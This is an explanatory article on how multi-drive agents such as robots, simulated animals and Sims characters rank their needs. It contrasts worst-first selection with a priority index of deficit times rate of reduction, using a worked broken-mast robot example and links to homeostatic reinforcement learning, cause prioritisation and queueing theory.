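# Ranking an agent's drives by how much effort can reduce them

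## Two ways to decide which need comes first

An animal, robot or simulated creature usually has several needs and only one body to meet them with. It may be short of energy, dirty and out of contact with its companions at once, and the action that relieves one need does nothing for the others or makes them worse. Researchers in robotics, artificial life and animal behaviour call the problem of choosing what to do next "action selection", and much of it consists of ranking the needs.

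An agent can rank its needs by how bad a state each one is in, with the worst first. It can also rank them by how much an hour of effort would improve each one, usually with extra weight for serious needs. The two rankings often agree, but they differ when a need is in a terrible state and effort would do little or nothing to improve it.

### Drives, targets and deficits

The vocabulary comes from physiology, where homeostasis is the process by which a living body keeps its temperature, blood sugar and water content close to target values. Moerland, Broekens and Jonker (2017), in *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots*, trace the idea of internal drives to Hull's 1943 drive reduction theory, which treats the reduction of drives as a central cause of learning. To explain why a machine would need anything like hunger, they compare a robot's energy level to a person's sugar level,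 and its mechanical integrity to the bodily integrity that pain protects.

A *drive* is a component of an agent that tracks one need and presses for actions that serve it. A *deficit* is the distance between a need's present level and its target. If need $i$ has target $h_i^*$ and present level $h_i$, its deficit is

$$d_i = |h_i^* - h_i|,$$

rescaled here to run from 0 (the need is met) to 100 (total failure). Usage varies: Moerland and colleagues call the number $d_i$ itself the drive, while Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, separate the need, which is the deviation from the target, from the drive, which is the process that links the need to behaviour. Levels also move over time. In the simplest model that Moerland and colleagues describe, a level rises when the agent consumes the matching resource and slips a little on every other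 step.

In classical drive theory, a larger deviation produces a stronger drive. *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024) notes that the theory does not specify what an agent with several strong drives should do.

### Serving the worst need first

An agent following the *worst-first rule* serves the drive with the largest deficit, then checks its drives again. Working robots use similar rules. In *Learning Behaviors by an Autonomous Social Robot with Motivations*, Castro-González, Malfaz and colleagues (2014) gave a laboratory robot called Maggie four drives (energy, boredom, loneliness and calm), each with an ideal value of 0. The strength of each motivation depends on its matching drive and on outside stimuli, such as music or a person close by. The strongest motivation becomes dominant, and the robot learns by trial which actions suit that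 motivation.

Part of the rule's appeal is that it needs no forecast. The robot reads its gauges and compares four numbers; it does not need to know what its actions will achieve. The rule also seems to guarantee that the robot forgets no need, since a deficit that keeps growing while the robot attends to other things must sooner or later become the largest. Pihlakas (2025), in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, values this kind of balance as a safety property. An agent whose needs must all reach a sufficient level cannot pursue one and ignore the rest, and it moves its attention to "whichever is most pressing". (His own formula adds up squared deviations, so he is not proposing strict worst-first.)

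Both advantages come with conditions. Comparing deficits requires a common scale, so someone has to decide how much dust is as bad as a half-empty battery. *An Adaptive Robot Motivational System* (Konidaris and Barto, 2006) explicitly requires drive levels to be comparable. A slow-growing drive can also wait a long time before it is served. While the robot Maggie was learning, the motivations tied to such drives seldom became dominant. In one session of 400 steps, the learned values for relaxation, whose drive grew most slowly, went long stretches without an update. Castro-González and colleagues therefore raised the drive behind the least often dominant motivation to its maximum at intervals, so that the robot would practise serving it.

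Unlike many agents, Maggie had an action that could relieve each of its drives: charging, dancing, switching off the music, or having a friendly exchange with a person. The guarantee that no need is forgotten depends on this, because the robot addresses a growing deficit only if it can reduce the deficits ranked above it.

### A robot with a broken mast

Suppose a maintenance robot works alone at a remote site and has the four drives below. Its radio mast has snapped, and nothing it can do will restore contact. It also has a worn joint, which it can repair only by working for ten hours without interruption, and the joint does not improve until the work is finished.

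| Drive | Deficit at the start | Change in an hour of service | Change in an hour without service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio contact | 100 | none | none |
| Charge | 60 | −20 | +4 |
| Dust | 30 | −25 | +5 |
| Worn joint | 80 | none until the tenth unbroken hour | none |

Under the worst-first rule, the robot goes to the mast because its contact deficit, at 100, is the largest in the column. An hour later the contact deficit is still 100, so the robot stays. Meanwhile, its charge deficit rises by 4 an hour, from 60 to 100 in ten hours, and the robot stops with a flat battery. The charger was working, and three hours there at the start would have brought the charge deficit to zero.

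This is *fixation*, in which one drive keeps control of the agent even though serving it achieves nothing. The rule cannot end the fixation because the only fact that could release the robot is that its work is useless, and the rule ignores what work achieves.

A deficit of 100 is extreme, so suppose instead that the contact deficit is 90 and the mast is still beyond repair. The robot chooses again every hour and, in a tie, continues its current task. It spends the first eight hours at the mast, until the charge deficit reaches 92. One hour of charging lowers that to 72, and from hour 9 the robot settles into a loop.

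| Hour | Charge deficit | Dust deficit | What the robot serves next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 72 | 75 | contact |
| 10 | 76 | 80 | contact |
| 11 | 80 | 85 | contact |
| 12 | 84 | 90 | contact |
| 13 | 88 | 95 | dust |
| 14 | 92 | 70 | charge |
| 15 | 72 | 75 | contact, and the loop repeats |

The robot survives, in poor condition. It spends four hours out of every six at the mast, and over the loop the charge deficit averages 82 and the dust deficit 82.5. Yet it does no less charging and cleaning than a well-run robot would. An hour of charging removes 20 points and an hour of cleaning removes 25, and in each case that is how much the deficit grows in the other five hours. One hour in six for each task therefore holds both deficits steady at any level, including close to zero. They stay high because the useless need makes the robot ignore every deficit below 90, so the needs that grow rise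 to about 90 and remain near it.

The robot never repairs the joint, because the joint's deficit stays at 80 and so never passes 90. Yet it could have done so safely. One hour of charging at the start would leave charge at 40 and dust at 35, and during the ten hours of repair they would rise to 80 and 85, which is high but short of failure. This is *neglect*, in which the agent never, or almost never, serves a drive that it could relieve. Fixation causes the neglect here, but an agent can neglect a need without being fixated on anything.

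A more careful form of the rule compares the outcomes of actions, but it also fails in the robot's case. Decision theorists call it maximin, which *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values* (Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, 2021) defines as maximising the value of the lowest member of a set. Applied to deficits, it becomes minimax, which selects the action that leaves the largest deficit as small as possible. With contact at 100, the largest deficit is 100 whatever the robot does, so minimax ranks charging and polishing the mast equally. Humphrys had already identified this failure in *Minimize the Worst Unhappiness (revisited)*, a chapter of his 1997 thesis *Action selection methods using reinforcement learning*.

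Smith and colleagues raise a related worry about agents with dozens of objectives. If such an agent compares each action with doing nothing, almost every action will make at least one objective slightly worse, so under a strict maximin rule the agent will usually do nothing. They use this to argue for softer rules, but their experiments used only two objectives at a time.

### Ranking needs by what effort would change

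An engineer who knew the mast was broken could switch off the contact drive. That handles only one known fault, and it requires a forecast that effort will fail, which the worst-first rule was supposed to do without. The alternative rule uses such a forecast in every choice. For each drive, the agent estimates how much an hour of effort would reduce the deficit and weights that reduction by how serious a deficit of that size is. The result is the drive's priority index, and the agent serves the drive with the highest one. While the mast is broken, the contact drive scores zero however large its deficit, because an hour of effort would not reduce it.

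Some existing designs partly rank needs by how much effort can reduce them. Khan (2025), in *[Social] Allostasis*, simulated small societies of artificial animals with two needs, energy and company. Each animal multiplies each need's deficit by one plus the perceived availability of what would relieve it, then eats or touches a companion, depending on which need has the higher product. An energy deficit of 0.5 with no food in sight gives 0.5. A social deficit of 0.3 with a companion fully available gives 0.6, so company comes first, whereas worst-first would have put food first.

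With availability running from 0 to 1, Khan's formula gives the robot's need for contact a priority of 100 and its need for charge a priority of 120 when the charging dock is in view, so the robot charges first. Once the charge deficit drops below 50, the priority of charging stays below 100 even with the dock in view, and the robot goes back to the mast. The formula raises the priority of a need when the agent sees a chance to relieve it, but does not lower the priority of needs that the agent cannot relieve.

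Yoshida and colleagues review a framework that comes closer. It combines all the deviations into one distance from the ideal state and rewards an action by how much it reduces that distance. With Euclidean distance, the robot starts about 144.6 from its ideal. An hour at the mast increases the distance to 147.4, because charge and dust get worse, while an hour of charging reduces it to 138.7. The mast still contributes the largest term, but the robot gains no reward by working on it. This result depends on the exponent used in the distance. As the exponent rises from 2 towards infinity, the distance approaches the single largest deviation, and the hour of charging gradually stops affecting it.

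Pihlakas's essay contains both ways of thinking. It refers to "whichever is most pressing", and it also remarks that a nearly satisfied need offers little "bang for the buck", so effort does more good elsewhere. The two approaches lead to the same choice when needs respond equally well to effort. For the robot, the first leads to the mast and the second to the charger.

Whether the alternative rule avoids fixation depends on where its forecasts come from, since a robot that wrongly expects success at the mast will stay there just as long. The rule is also biased against needs that respond slowly, because it favours quick improvement. Some designers have deliberately done the opposite. In their account of Konidaris's work, Moerland and colleagues mention priority settings that an agent can adjust as it goes, for example by giving more importance to resources that are harder to obtain so that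 they get priority earlier, whereas the alternative rule would rank a need lower for the same difficulty.

### Impossible, expensive, or wrongly given up

Someone who watches only the robot's gauges can't tell apart three causes of a large deficit that doesn't fall. The need may be impossible to relieve, like contact when the mast has snapped. It may take a lot of effort to relieve, like the joint, whose deficit still reads 80 after nine hours of repair. On the gauges, those hours look the same as nine hours wasted on the mast. Or the robot may wrongly believe that it can't relieve the need. Suppose it tried its charging dock several times during a power cut, concluded that charging does not work, and has not tried since. The charge deficit climbs, and the robot never gets the evidence that would correct its estimate.

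These three situations call for different responses. The robot should leave an impossible need alone, at least until circumstances change. If a need takes a lot of effort to reduce, the robot has to compare that work with what else it could do in the same hours, and the work may well be worth doing. If it has wrongly given up on a need, it should try again. Under worst-first, the distinction hardly matters because the robot goes to the largest deficit in all three situations. But when priority depends on expected improvement, the robot will ignore a need if it mistakenly estimates that improvement as zero.

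*A Model for Combination of External and Internal Stimuli* describes a case close to the mistaken one, in which a simulated animal is very hungry and mildly thirsty and has perceived water but no food. In one setting of the model, a behaviour can start only when an internal need and a matching outside signal occur together, so the animal drinks, loses time it could have spent finding food, and grows hungrier. With this setting, the model treats food out of sight as if it were out of reach. Khan's formula avoids this because the "one plus" keeps an unmet need at its full deficit when nothing in view would relieve it, and his animals wander in search of resources when they see none. The same "one plus" sends the robot back to its mast, because the formula gives an availability of zero both to food the animal has not yet found and to a mast that nobody can mend.

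## Computing a priority from deficit and rate of reduction

The agent calculates a drive's priority index from two inputs. The cost curve, $C(x)$, gives the harm done by a deficit of size $x$. The rate of reduction, $r$, is the number of points by which the agent expects an hour of effort to reduce the deficit.

### From cost curve to index

If an hour of work lowers a deficit from $x$ to $x - r$, the cost falls by $C(x) - C(x-r)$. Over a short enough stretch the curve is nearly straight, so the fall is close to the slope of the curve times the distance covered:

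$$C(x) - C(x-r) \approx C'(x)\,r.$$

The slope $C'(x)$ is the harm that one more point of deficit would add. The product on the right is the priority index.

A common choice is $C(x) = x^2/2$, which makes each further point of deficit worse than the one before. Dividing by two makes the slope $x$, so the index is the deficit times the rate of reduction.

| Drive | Deficit $x$ | Rate $r$ | Index $x \times r$ | Exact fall in cost |
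|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | 60 | 20 | 1200 | 1000 |
| Dust | 30 | 25 | 750 | 437.5 |
| Worn joint | 80 | 8 | 640 | 608 |
| Radio contact | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Charge ranks first and contact last. If the robot ranked its drives by rate alone, it would start with the dust, its smallest deficit, because cleaning is the quickest job. The joint's rate of 8 points per hour is an average over a ten-hour repair, but the full 80-point improvement comes only when the repair is done.

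The last column shows how rough the approximation is. The slope flattens as a deficit shrinks, so the index overstates the gain by $r^2/2$. That is 32 for the joint but 312.5 for dust, which is enough to reverse their ranking. An hour of cleaning removes most of the dust, and a straight-line estimate is inaccurate for so large a change. When one unit of effort clears a large share of a deficit, the agent should compute the difference in cost directly.

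Here are the robot's first hours under the index. An hour of cleaning cannot remove more dust than there is, so the rate for dust drops to 10 and then 15 in the last two rows.

| Hours elapsed | Charge deficit | Dust deficit | Charge index | Dust index | Joint index | What the robot serves next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 30 | 1200 | 750 | 640 | charge |
| 1 | 40 | 35 | 800 | 875 | 640 | dust |
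| 2 | 44 | 10 | 880 | 100 | 640 | charge |
| 3 | 24 | 15 | 480 | 225 | 640 | joint |

Within three hours, the robot has brought the battery and dust to good levels without spending any time at the mast. It then turns to the joint, which it never reached under worst-first.

### Uncertain success and costly effort

If an hour's effort on a job succeeds with probability $q$ and removes $s$ points when it does, the expected rate is $r = qs$. A charging dock that works half the time has a rate of 10, and the charge index drops to 600, below the indices for dust and the joint. A robot that gave up on its dock after a power cut has in effect set $q$ to zero.

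The plain index is the same for a certain 10-point reduction and an even chance of a 20-point reduction, but the exact calculation gives them different values. From a charge deficit of 60, the certain reduction lowers the cost by 550, while the gamble lowers it by 500 on average. The gamble is worth less because the second 10 points removed lower the cost by less than the first 10.

Effort can also use up things other than time, such as motor life or spare parts. A designer can subtract this loss from the index or divide the index by it, and the choice can change the ranking. Suppose an hour of charging causes a loss of 600 and an hour of cleaning causes a loss of 300, in the same units as the index. Subtraction leaves 600 for charging and 450 for cleaning, so charging ranks first. Division gives 2 for charging and 2.5 for cleaning, so cleaning ranks first. Division makes sense when the loss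 comes out of a fixed supply that other jobs could use, because it ranks jobs by what each unit of that supply achieves. Subtraction is right when time is the scarce resource and the loss only reduces the benefit of the work. Subtraction can also show that no job is worth doing, because its result can be negative, whereas dividing a positive index by a positive loss always gives a positive result.

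### How steep the curve should be

Squaring is only one way to make large deficits count for more. Take $C(x) = x^p/p$, where a larger exponent $p$ makes the curve steeper. The slope is $x^{p-1}$, and multiplying it by the rate of reduction $r$ gives the index, $x^{p-1}r$. At $p = 1$ the index depends only on the rate. At $p = 2$ reducing a deficit of 100 by one point is worth twice as much as reducing a deficit of 50 by one point, and at $p = 5$ it is worth sixteen times as much.

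For two drives $a$ and $b$, where $a$ has the larger deficit and $b$ the faster rate, $a$ overtakes $b$ once

$$p > 1 + \frac{\ln(r_b/r_a)}{\ln(x_a/x_b)}.$$

For the joint against charge, the ratio of rates is 2.5 and the ratio of deficits is 4/3, which gives a threshold of about 4.2.

Now suppose the mast is almost hopeless rather than completely hopeless, and an hour of work there reduces the contact deficit by 0.01 points. Restoring contact would take 10,000 hours, well over a year of continuous effort.

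| Exponent $p$ | Drive with the highest index |
|---|---|
| 1 to about 1.3 | dust |
| about 1.3 to 4.2 | charge |
| about 4.2 to 31 | worn joint |
| above about 31 | radio contact |

Above an exponent of about 31, the robot returns to the mast and fixates again. This would not happen at any finite exponent if the rate were exactly zero, but a robot that estimates its rates from experience will rarely get exactly zero. As the exponent grows, the ratio of deficits outweighs any ratio of rates, so the ranking approaches worst-first among the drives that respond to effort at all.

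An exponent of 31 is an unlikely choice, but much lower exponents also shrink the margin for error. At $p = 2$, contact outranks charge only if the robot mistakenly estimates that its work at the mast yields more than 12 points an hour. At $p = 4$, an estimate of about 4.3 is enough, and at $p = 10$, about 1.1. A designer who wants severe needs to come first therefore also requires better forecasts of what can be relieved.

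The index is also more sensitive to the choice of measurement scale than worst-first is. If the designer measured dust on a scale twice as long, a deficit of 30 would become 60 and an hour's cleaning would remove 50 points. Dust's priority would double under worst-first. Under the squared cost, its index would quadruple, from 750 to 3000, and dust would move ahead of charge. The exponent and the scales together determine how much mild trouble outweighs one severe need, so choosing them is a value judgement that can't be derived from the arithmetic.

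### Squared costs and falling drives in animals

In *On the Fitness of Behavior Sequences* (1976), the biologists Richard Sibly and David McFarland modelled behaviour as a sequence in which an animal incurs a cost at every moment that grows as the square of each deficit. The square is a reasonable approximation near the target, because almost any smooth curve looks like a parabola close to its lowest point. This justification doesn't hold far from the target. An empty battery stops a household robot altogether, which a parabola fitted to small deficits would not predict. Choosing what to do each hour by the product of deficit and rate gives the lowest total cost only under particular conditions on how the needs change.

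Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, brought the same thinking into reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial which actions earn the most reward. Models of that kind usually take the reward as given. Keramati and Gutkin derive it from the body instead. Theirs is the framework that Yoshida and colleagues review, which rewards an action by how much it reduces the agent's distance from its ideal state. The measure of distance is the drive function

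$$D(H) = \Big(\sum_i |h_i^* - h_i|^n\Big)^{1/m},$$

where $H$ is the list of present levels and the parameters $n$ and $m$ set its shape. (Keramati and Gutkin describe $m = n = 1$ as Euclidean distance, but that setting simply adds up the deviations. Yoshida and colleagues give the correct values, $m = n = 2$.)

The priority index is a first approximation of the reward, calculated by multiplying the size of the outcome by the slope of the drive function. Keramati and Gutkin point out that several older models, which multiplied deprivation by the size of the outcome, are linear versions of their own model. The linear versions don't account for overshooting. A slightly hungry animal benefits from a small meal, but a very large meal can take it past its target and produce a negative reward.

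Their central result is an equivalence. An agent that maximises its rewards, counting later ones for less, also minimises its deviations, counting later ones for less in the same way. In discrete steps the reason fits on one line. Write $d_t$ for the drive function at step $t$ and $\gamma$ for the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks the weight of each later step. Then

$$\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t (d_t - d_{t+1}) = d_0 - (1-\gamma)\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t d_{t+1}.$$

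The left side is total discounted reward. On the right, $d_0$ is the agent's starting state, which it cannot change, so the agent can raise the total only by lowering the discounted sum of its future deviations.

This requires discounting. If $\gamma = 1$, the total reward depends only on the first and last states, because the changes in between cancel out. Keramati and Gutkin compare this to a walk in the hills, where the net change in height depends only on where the walker starts and finishes. A robot that let its battery run almost flat and then refilled it would receive the same total reward as one that kept it topped up throughout.

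Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*, note that the internal state in the 2014 model doesn't change while the agent does nothing, so an agent that reaches its targets once can stop acting for good. This matters for any machine with a battery, which drains even when the machine is idle. Laurencon and colleagues rebuilt the theory in continuous time, with needs that drift without any action by the agent, and showed that the equivalence still holds. They also left out the priority weights that Konidaris and Barto had given to resources that are hard to reach. Their agent explores to learn how much of each resource it can get, and adjusts its behaviour to that.

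The equivalence concerns whole courses of action, while the priority index covers only the next hour. Keramati and Gutkin's account of tolerance to ethanol shows how the two can lead to different choices. Ethanol lowers an animal's body temperature. When a distinctive cue came before each daily injection, the drop faded over eight days because the animals learned to warm themselves at the cue. On the first day without ethanol, the cue sent their temperature above normal. In the simulation, the agent chooses at the cue between warming up and doing nothing, and it learns to warm up because its reward is the discounted sum of drive reductions over the next 24 hours. Choosing by the index at the cue would rule out warming up, since the animal's temperature is on target and warming moves it away.

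### One hopeless need can shrink every reward

Folding all deviations into one distance has a side effect. Take the Euclidean version and give the robot only two needs, charge and contact. With the mast intact and contact at 0, an hour of charging moves the robot from a distance of 60 to a distance of 40 and earns 20. With the mast broken and contact at 100, the same hour moves it from

$$\sqrt{100^2 + 60^2} \approx 116.6 \quad\text{to}\quad \sqrt{100^2 + 40^2} \approx 107.7$$

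and earns about 8.9. The battery gains exactly as much in both cases.

The ranking of actions stays the same. Every option starts from the same state, and taking a square root never changes which of two sums is smaller, so charging still beats polishing the mast. But once the robot subtracts a penalty for effort, the broken mast can make it neglect its battery, even though it spends no time on the mast. At a penalty of 10 per hour, charging is worthwhile while the mast is intact. With the mast broken, the robot sits still at a charge deficit of 60 and doesn't start charging until the deficit reaches about 68. At a penalty of 14 it never charges, because the reward would be only about 13.4 even at a deficit of 100. The battery then runs flat even though the robot is next to a working charger.

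Keramati and Gutkin present this interaction as a strength of the model. When $n > m > 1$, a larger deficit in one need lowers the reward for relieving another. This matches animal behaviour, in which a shortage of calcium reduces appetite for phosphorus and hunger inhibits sexual behaviour. The suppression helps a starving animal that can look for food, because it reduces distractions. It does not help when nothing can relieve the dominant need, and the model has no term that distinguishes the two cases.

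The reward shrinks because the root is taken over the whole sum. With $n = 4$ and $m = 2$, the broken mast cuts the reward for the same hour of charging from 2000 to about 501. Without the root, the contact term, which is the same before and after charging, cancels out of the difference. The plain sum is therefore safer for an agent whose effort counts against its reward and that may have needs it cannot relieve.

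### Advertised relief in The Sims

*The Sims*, a computer game released in 2000, applied a version of the index to simulated people living in a house full of useful objects. *"Find Best Action" Primitive* (Doornbos, 1997), a design document for the game, describes the scoring. Each interaction with an object advertises how much it can raise each of a person's motives, the game's word for levels such as hunger and energy. A small program attached to the interaction can adjust those numbers to the person or rule the interaction out. The game then scores the interaction by subtracting the person's current happiness from their happiness with the advertised gains added.

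Happiness is an average over the motives, with a cutoff for each motive above which further improvement adds nothing. A well-fed person therefore gives a score of zero to an interaction that offers only food. A motive that no object can improve attracts no effort, however low it falls, because there is nothing to score. Distance acts as the price of effort, and the document divides by it:

$$\text{attenuated score} = \frac{\text{score}}{a \times \text{distance} + 1},$$

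where $a$ is a constant set for each interaction. With $a = 0.1$, an object 30 units away keeps a quarter of its score.

The same document describes how fixation can return. If an interaction fails, nothing in the calculation changes, so the person will probably keep choosing it. Doornbos suggests that the game may need to record failed interactions and screen them out. As with the broken mast, the interaction advertises relief, and the advertisement doesn't change when an attempt delivers none.

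An accurate advertisement can also cause trouble. The example object in *Some notes on programming objects in The Sims* (Forbus and Wright, 2001) is a Joy Booth, a converted shower that advertises company, fun and good mood in one dose and delivers all three. Early versions were so attractive that characters kept using the booth until they collapsed. In the version the notes describe, they still miss sleep and let their friendships weaken to use it. Each use scored highest as the next action, but the score did not account for the harm that built up beyond that action.

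In the finished game, characters do not always choose the highest-scoring interaction. According to PC Gamer's *Will Wright says the original Sims AI was actually too good*, early characters ran their own lives better than players could, so the studio made each one pick at random from its highest-scoring options. The studio did this for the players, but it would also make a character less likely to keep repeating an interaction that fails, since it would sometimes pick another.

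Robert Zubek, a game developer, later described a variant with a much steeper curve. Hill and Horswill (2024), in *5000 Characters at Video Frame Rate using Declarative Programming*, used it to run a simulated state fair with six needs and 367 locations. Here a need has a level $v$, where higher is better, and an action that raises the level by $\delta$ scores

$$\frac{10}{v} - \frac{10}{v+\delta}.$$

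Raising a level from 10 to 20 scores 0.5, about 36 times more than the 0.014 or so for raising it from 80 to 90. Hill and Horswill then reduce the score with distance, but less steeply than Zubek did. Zubek divides by the square of the distance, which cuts a score by a factor of 10,000 at 100 units, while their formula cuts it by a factor of about 4.5. The calculation is fast, taking just under 0.3 milliseconds on a laptop for one choice by one character.

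In terms of deficits, with $v = 100 - x$, Zubek's curve is $10/(100 - x)$, which grows without limit as the deficit nears 100. If the joint again improves by 8 points an hour, it scores 0.14, against 0.08 for charge and 0.04 for dust, so the joint comes first. A contact deficit of exactly 100 would mean dividing by zero. If the deficit is 99.5 instead, and an hour at the mast reduces it by 0.01 points, contact scores 0.39, well ahead of the rest. This curve sends the robot back to a nearly hopeless mast with ordinary game settings, whereas the power curve needed an exponent of about 31 to do so. A designer who wants to use it for needs that can stay near total failure should set a minimum above zero for $v$.

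### Scale, tractability and neglectedness

People who compare charitable causes use the same quantity, broken into three factors. The careers charity 80,000 Hours, building on a definition by the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt, writes the good done by an extra unit of resources as

$$\underbrace{\frac{\text{good done}}{\text{\% of problem solved}}}_{\text{scale}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\text{\% of problem solved}}{\text{\% increase in resources}}}_{\text{tractability}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\text{\% increase in resources}}{\text{extra unit of resources}}}_{\text{neglectedness}}.$$

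The middle terms cancel and leave good done per extra unit, which for the robot is the fall in cost per hour. Suppose charging already gets four hours a day. One per cent of the charge deficit is 0.6 points, which is worth 36 at a slope of 60. An extra hour increases effort by 25% and removes a third of the deficit, so tractability is about 1.33. Neglectedness is 25% per hour. The product, $36 \times 1.33 \times 25$, is 1200, as before. For the mast, tractability is zero, so the product is zero regardless of how large the problem is or how few hours anyone has spent on it.

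If charging already got ten hours a day, neglectedness would fall to 10 and tractability would rise to 3.33, so the answer would still be 1200. The hours already spent matter only if they change what the next hour achieves. They often do, because people tend to do the easiest and most useful work first, which is why it makes sense to look for neglected causes. But the formula does not include this assumption of diminishing returns, and the assumption fails for a job like the joint, where the last hour is valuable because of the earlier ones.

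John Halstead raised a more basic objection in a 2019 essay on the framework. Anyone who knows all three factors well enough to multiply them can estimate cost-effectiveness directly. Without that knowledge, ranking causes on one or two of the factors may be misleading. Large, neglected problems are easy to find, and some are neglected because nobody can do anything about them.

An assessor who gives each factor a rough mark out of ten and adds the marks can easily make that mistake. The mast gets 10 for scale, 10 for neglectedness and 0 for tractability, a total of 20. Charging gets 6, 4 and 7, a total of 17, so the mast ranks first again. 80,000 Hours avoids this by using logarithmic scales, on which adding scores is the same as multiplying the underlying quantities. But zero has no logarithm, so even the lowest mark for tractability implies that a hopeless problem has some chance of progress,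 and a high enough score for scale can outweigh that mark.

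## When the rule is provably best: results from queueing theory

Operations researchers have long studied a problem with the same structure as the robot's. A server, such as a repair crew or a radio transmitter, can work on only one of several queues of jobs at a time. Each job adds a penalty for every hour it waits, and the problem is to choose which queue to serve next. The robot is a server in this sense if each point of deficit counts as one waiting job.

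| Agent with drives | Server with queues |
|---|---|
| Deficit | Backlog, the number of jobs waiting |
| Growth of the deficit | Arrival of new jobs |
| Rate of reduction | Service rate, the number of jobs the server finishes per hour |
| Slope of the cost curve | Holding cost, the cost per hour of one more waiting job |

In queueing theory, the priority index becomes holding cost times service rate. Theorists have proved that ranking jobs by this product minimizes cost under certain conditions, but they have also found that under others it leaves jobs waiting forever.

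The translation into queueing theory corrects how the robot's rates are measured. The rates so far have been net changes. An hour of charging, for example, lowers the charge deficit by 20 points. Without that hour the deficit would have risen by 4 points, so the service rate is 24 points per hour. The robot's first few choices are the same under either measure. But if a tank leaks as fast as the robot can pump, the net change is zero, and a robot that ranks by net change would abandon the tank as it abandons the mast, even though only pumping keeps the tank from emptying.

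### The c-mu rule

Under the *c-mu rule*, the server works on the class of jobs with the largest product $c\mu$, where $c$ is the class's holding cost and $\mu$ is its service rate.

For example, a leaking seal causes a loss of 6 an hour until someone fixes it, and the repair takes four hours. A jammed shutter causes a loss of 3 an hour and takes one hour to fix. The seal's index is $6 \times \tfrac14 = 1.5$ and the shutter's is $3 \times 1 = 3$.

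| Order | Seal fixed after | Shutter fixed after | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seal first | 4 hours | 5 hours | 24 + 15 = 39 |
| Shutter first | 5 hours | 1 hour | 30 + 3 = 33 |

Moving the shutter to the front makes the seal wait one more hour, which costs 6, and spares the shutter four hours, which saves 12. In general, if jobs $a$ and $b$ take $t_a$ and $t_b$ hours, doing $b$ before $a$ rather than after it saves

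$$c_b t_a - c_a t_b,$$

which is positive exactly when $c_b/t_b > c_a/t_a$. Since $\mu = 1/t$, that is the c-mu comparison. Swapping two neighbouring jobs does not affect when any other job finishes. So if a list has two neighbours in the wrong order, swapping them makes it cheaper, and the cheapest list runs from the highest index to the lowest.

Van Mieghem (1994), in *Dynamic Scheduling with Convex Delay Costs*, credits Smith with the first version of the result, for jobs that are all present at the start, and Cox and Smith with extending it to jobs that arrive at random. Buyukkoc, Varaiya and Walrand (1985), in *The cμ Rule Revisited*, showed that the result holds for any pattern of arrivals, provided the server can interrupt a job and service times are geometric, meaning that a job's chance of finishing in the next hour is the same however long the server has already worked on it.

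Because $c$ is constant, the ranking stays the same however long a queue gets. Suppose the top class needs 90% of the server's time and a lower class needs another 20%. The server keeps up with the top class but gives the lower class only half the time it needs, so the lower class's backlog grows without limit. If the top class needed all the server's time, the lower class would get none. When costs are linear, starving the lower class in this way minimizes total cost, so a designer who objects has to change the cost curve.

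### Costs that rise with waiting

In practice, Van Mieghem argues, delay costs are rarely linear. A customer who expects an order on Friday minds little about waiting until then and a good deal about waiting longer. He therefore lets the cost of a delay, $C_k$, be any convex curve, one whose slope never falls as the delay grows. Under his *generalised c-mu rule*, the server takes the oldest job from the class with the highest value of

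$$\mu_k\, C_k'(a_k),$$

where $a_k$ is how long that oldest job has waited. *Asymptotic optimality of the generalized cμ rule under model uncertainty* (2020) uses the length of the queue in place of the waiting time, which gives the robot's priority index exactly.

Van Mieghem calls his rule "myopic or greedy" because it is based only on the next moment. It can still come close to the best long-run policy because a server that never idles while work is waiting completes the same total hours of work in any order. The order affects only how the remaining work is divided among the classes. When costs are convex, the division with the lowest cost generally makes the index equal across classes, and serving the class with the highest index brings the indices closer together.

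The proof requires *heavy traffic*, meaning that the server is busy almost all the time. Van Mieghem considers a sequence of systems. The $n$-th runs for $n$ hours, and the gap between its workload and its capacity shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. For a run of 10,000 hours, the gap is about one per cent. Delays grow in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$, so they are short compared with the whole run but long compared with any single job. As $n$ grows, the cost under the rule approaches a lower bound on the cost of any policy.

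The robot is far from heavy traffic, since charging and cleaning together need only a third of its time and the joint needs ten hours once. Van Mieghem argues that scheduling matters most when capacity is scarce, and leaves open how well his rule does with plenty of spare capacity. Scheduling can also matter a great deal at a third of capacity, as the worst-first robot had the same light workload and still had average deficits above 80.

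### Backlog times rate

A second line of research offers a guarantee that covers lightly loaded servers. *Stability Properties of Constrained Queueing Systems and Scheduling Policies for Maximum Throughput* (Tassiulas and Ephremides, 1992) introduced the policy now called MaxWeight for radio networks in which only certain sets of transmitters can operate at once. *Throughput-Optimal Opportunistic Scheduling in the Presence of Flow-Level Dynamics* (Liu, Ying and Srikant, 2009) describes its simplest form, for one base station that sends to one user at a time. The station multiplies each user's backlog by the rate at which that user can currently receive data, and sends to the user with the largest product.

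The product comes from trying to shrink the sum of squared backlogs. Let queue $i$ have backlog $Q_i$, and in the next hour let $a_i$ jobs arrive and the server offer $s_i$ units of service. The new backlog is $Q_i + a_i - s_i$, or zero if that is negative. With $V = \tfrac12 \sum_i Q_i^2$, multiplying out the square gives

$$\Delta V \le \tfrac12 \sum_i (a_i - s_i)^2 + \sum_i Q_i a_i - \sum_i Q_i s_i.$$

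The first sum stays below some constant $B$ however long the queues become, and the server has no influence on the second, so its choice of queue should depend on the third. When the server works on one queue at a time, the only non-zero term in that sum is the chosen queue's backlog times its service rate. The server should therefore pick the queue for which this product is largest. The product is the priority index for squared costs.

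The same inequality shows that the backlogs stay under control. Suppose that someone who knew all the arrival rates could draw up a timetable that serves every queue faster than its jobs arrive, with a margin of $\varepsilon$. MaxWeight makes the third sum at least as large as the timetable does, so on average

$$\Delta V \le B - \varepsilon \sum_i Q_i.$$

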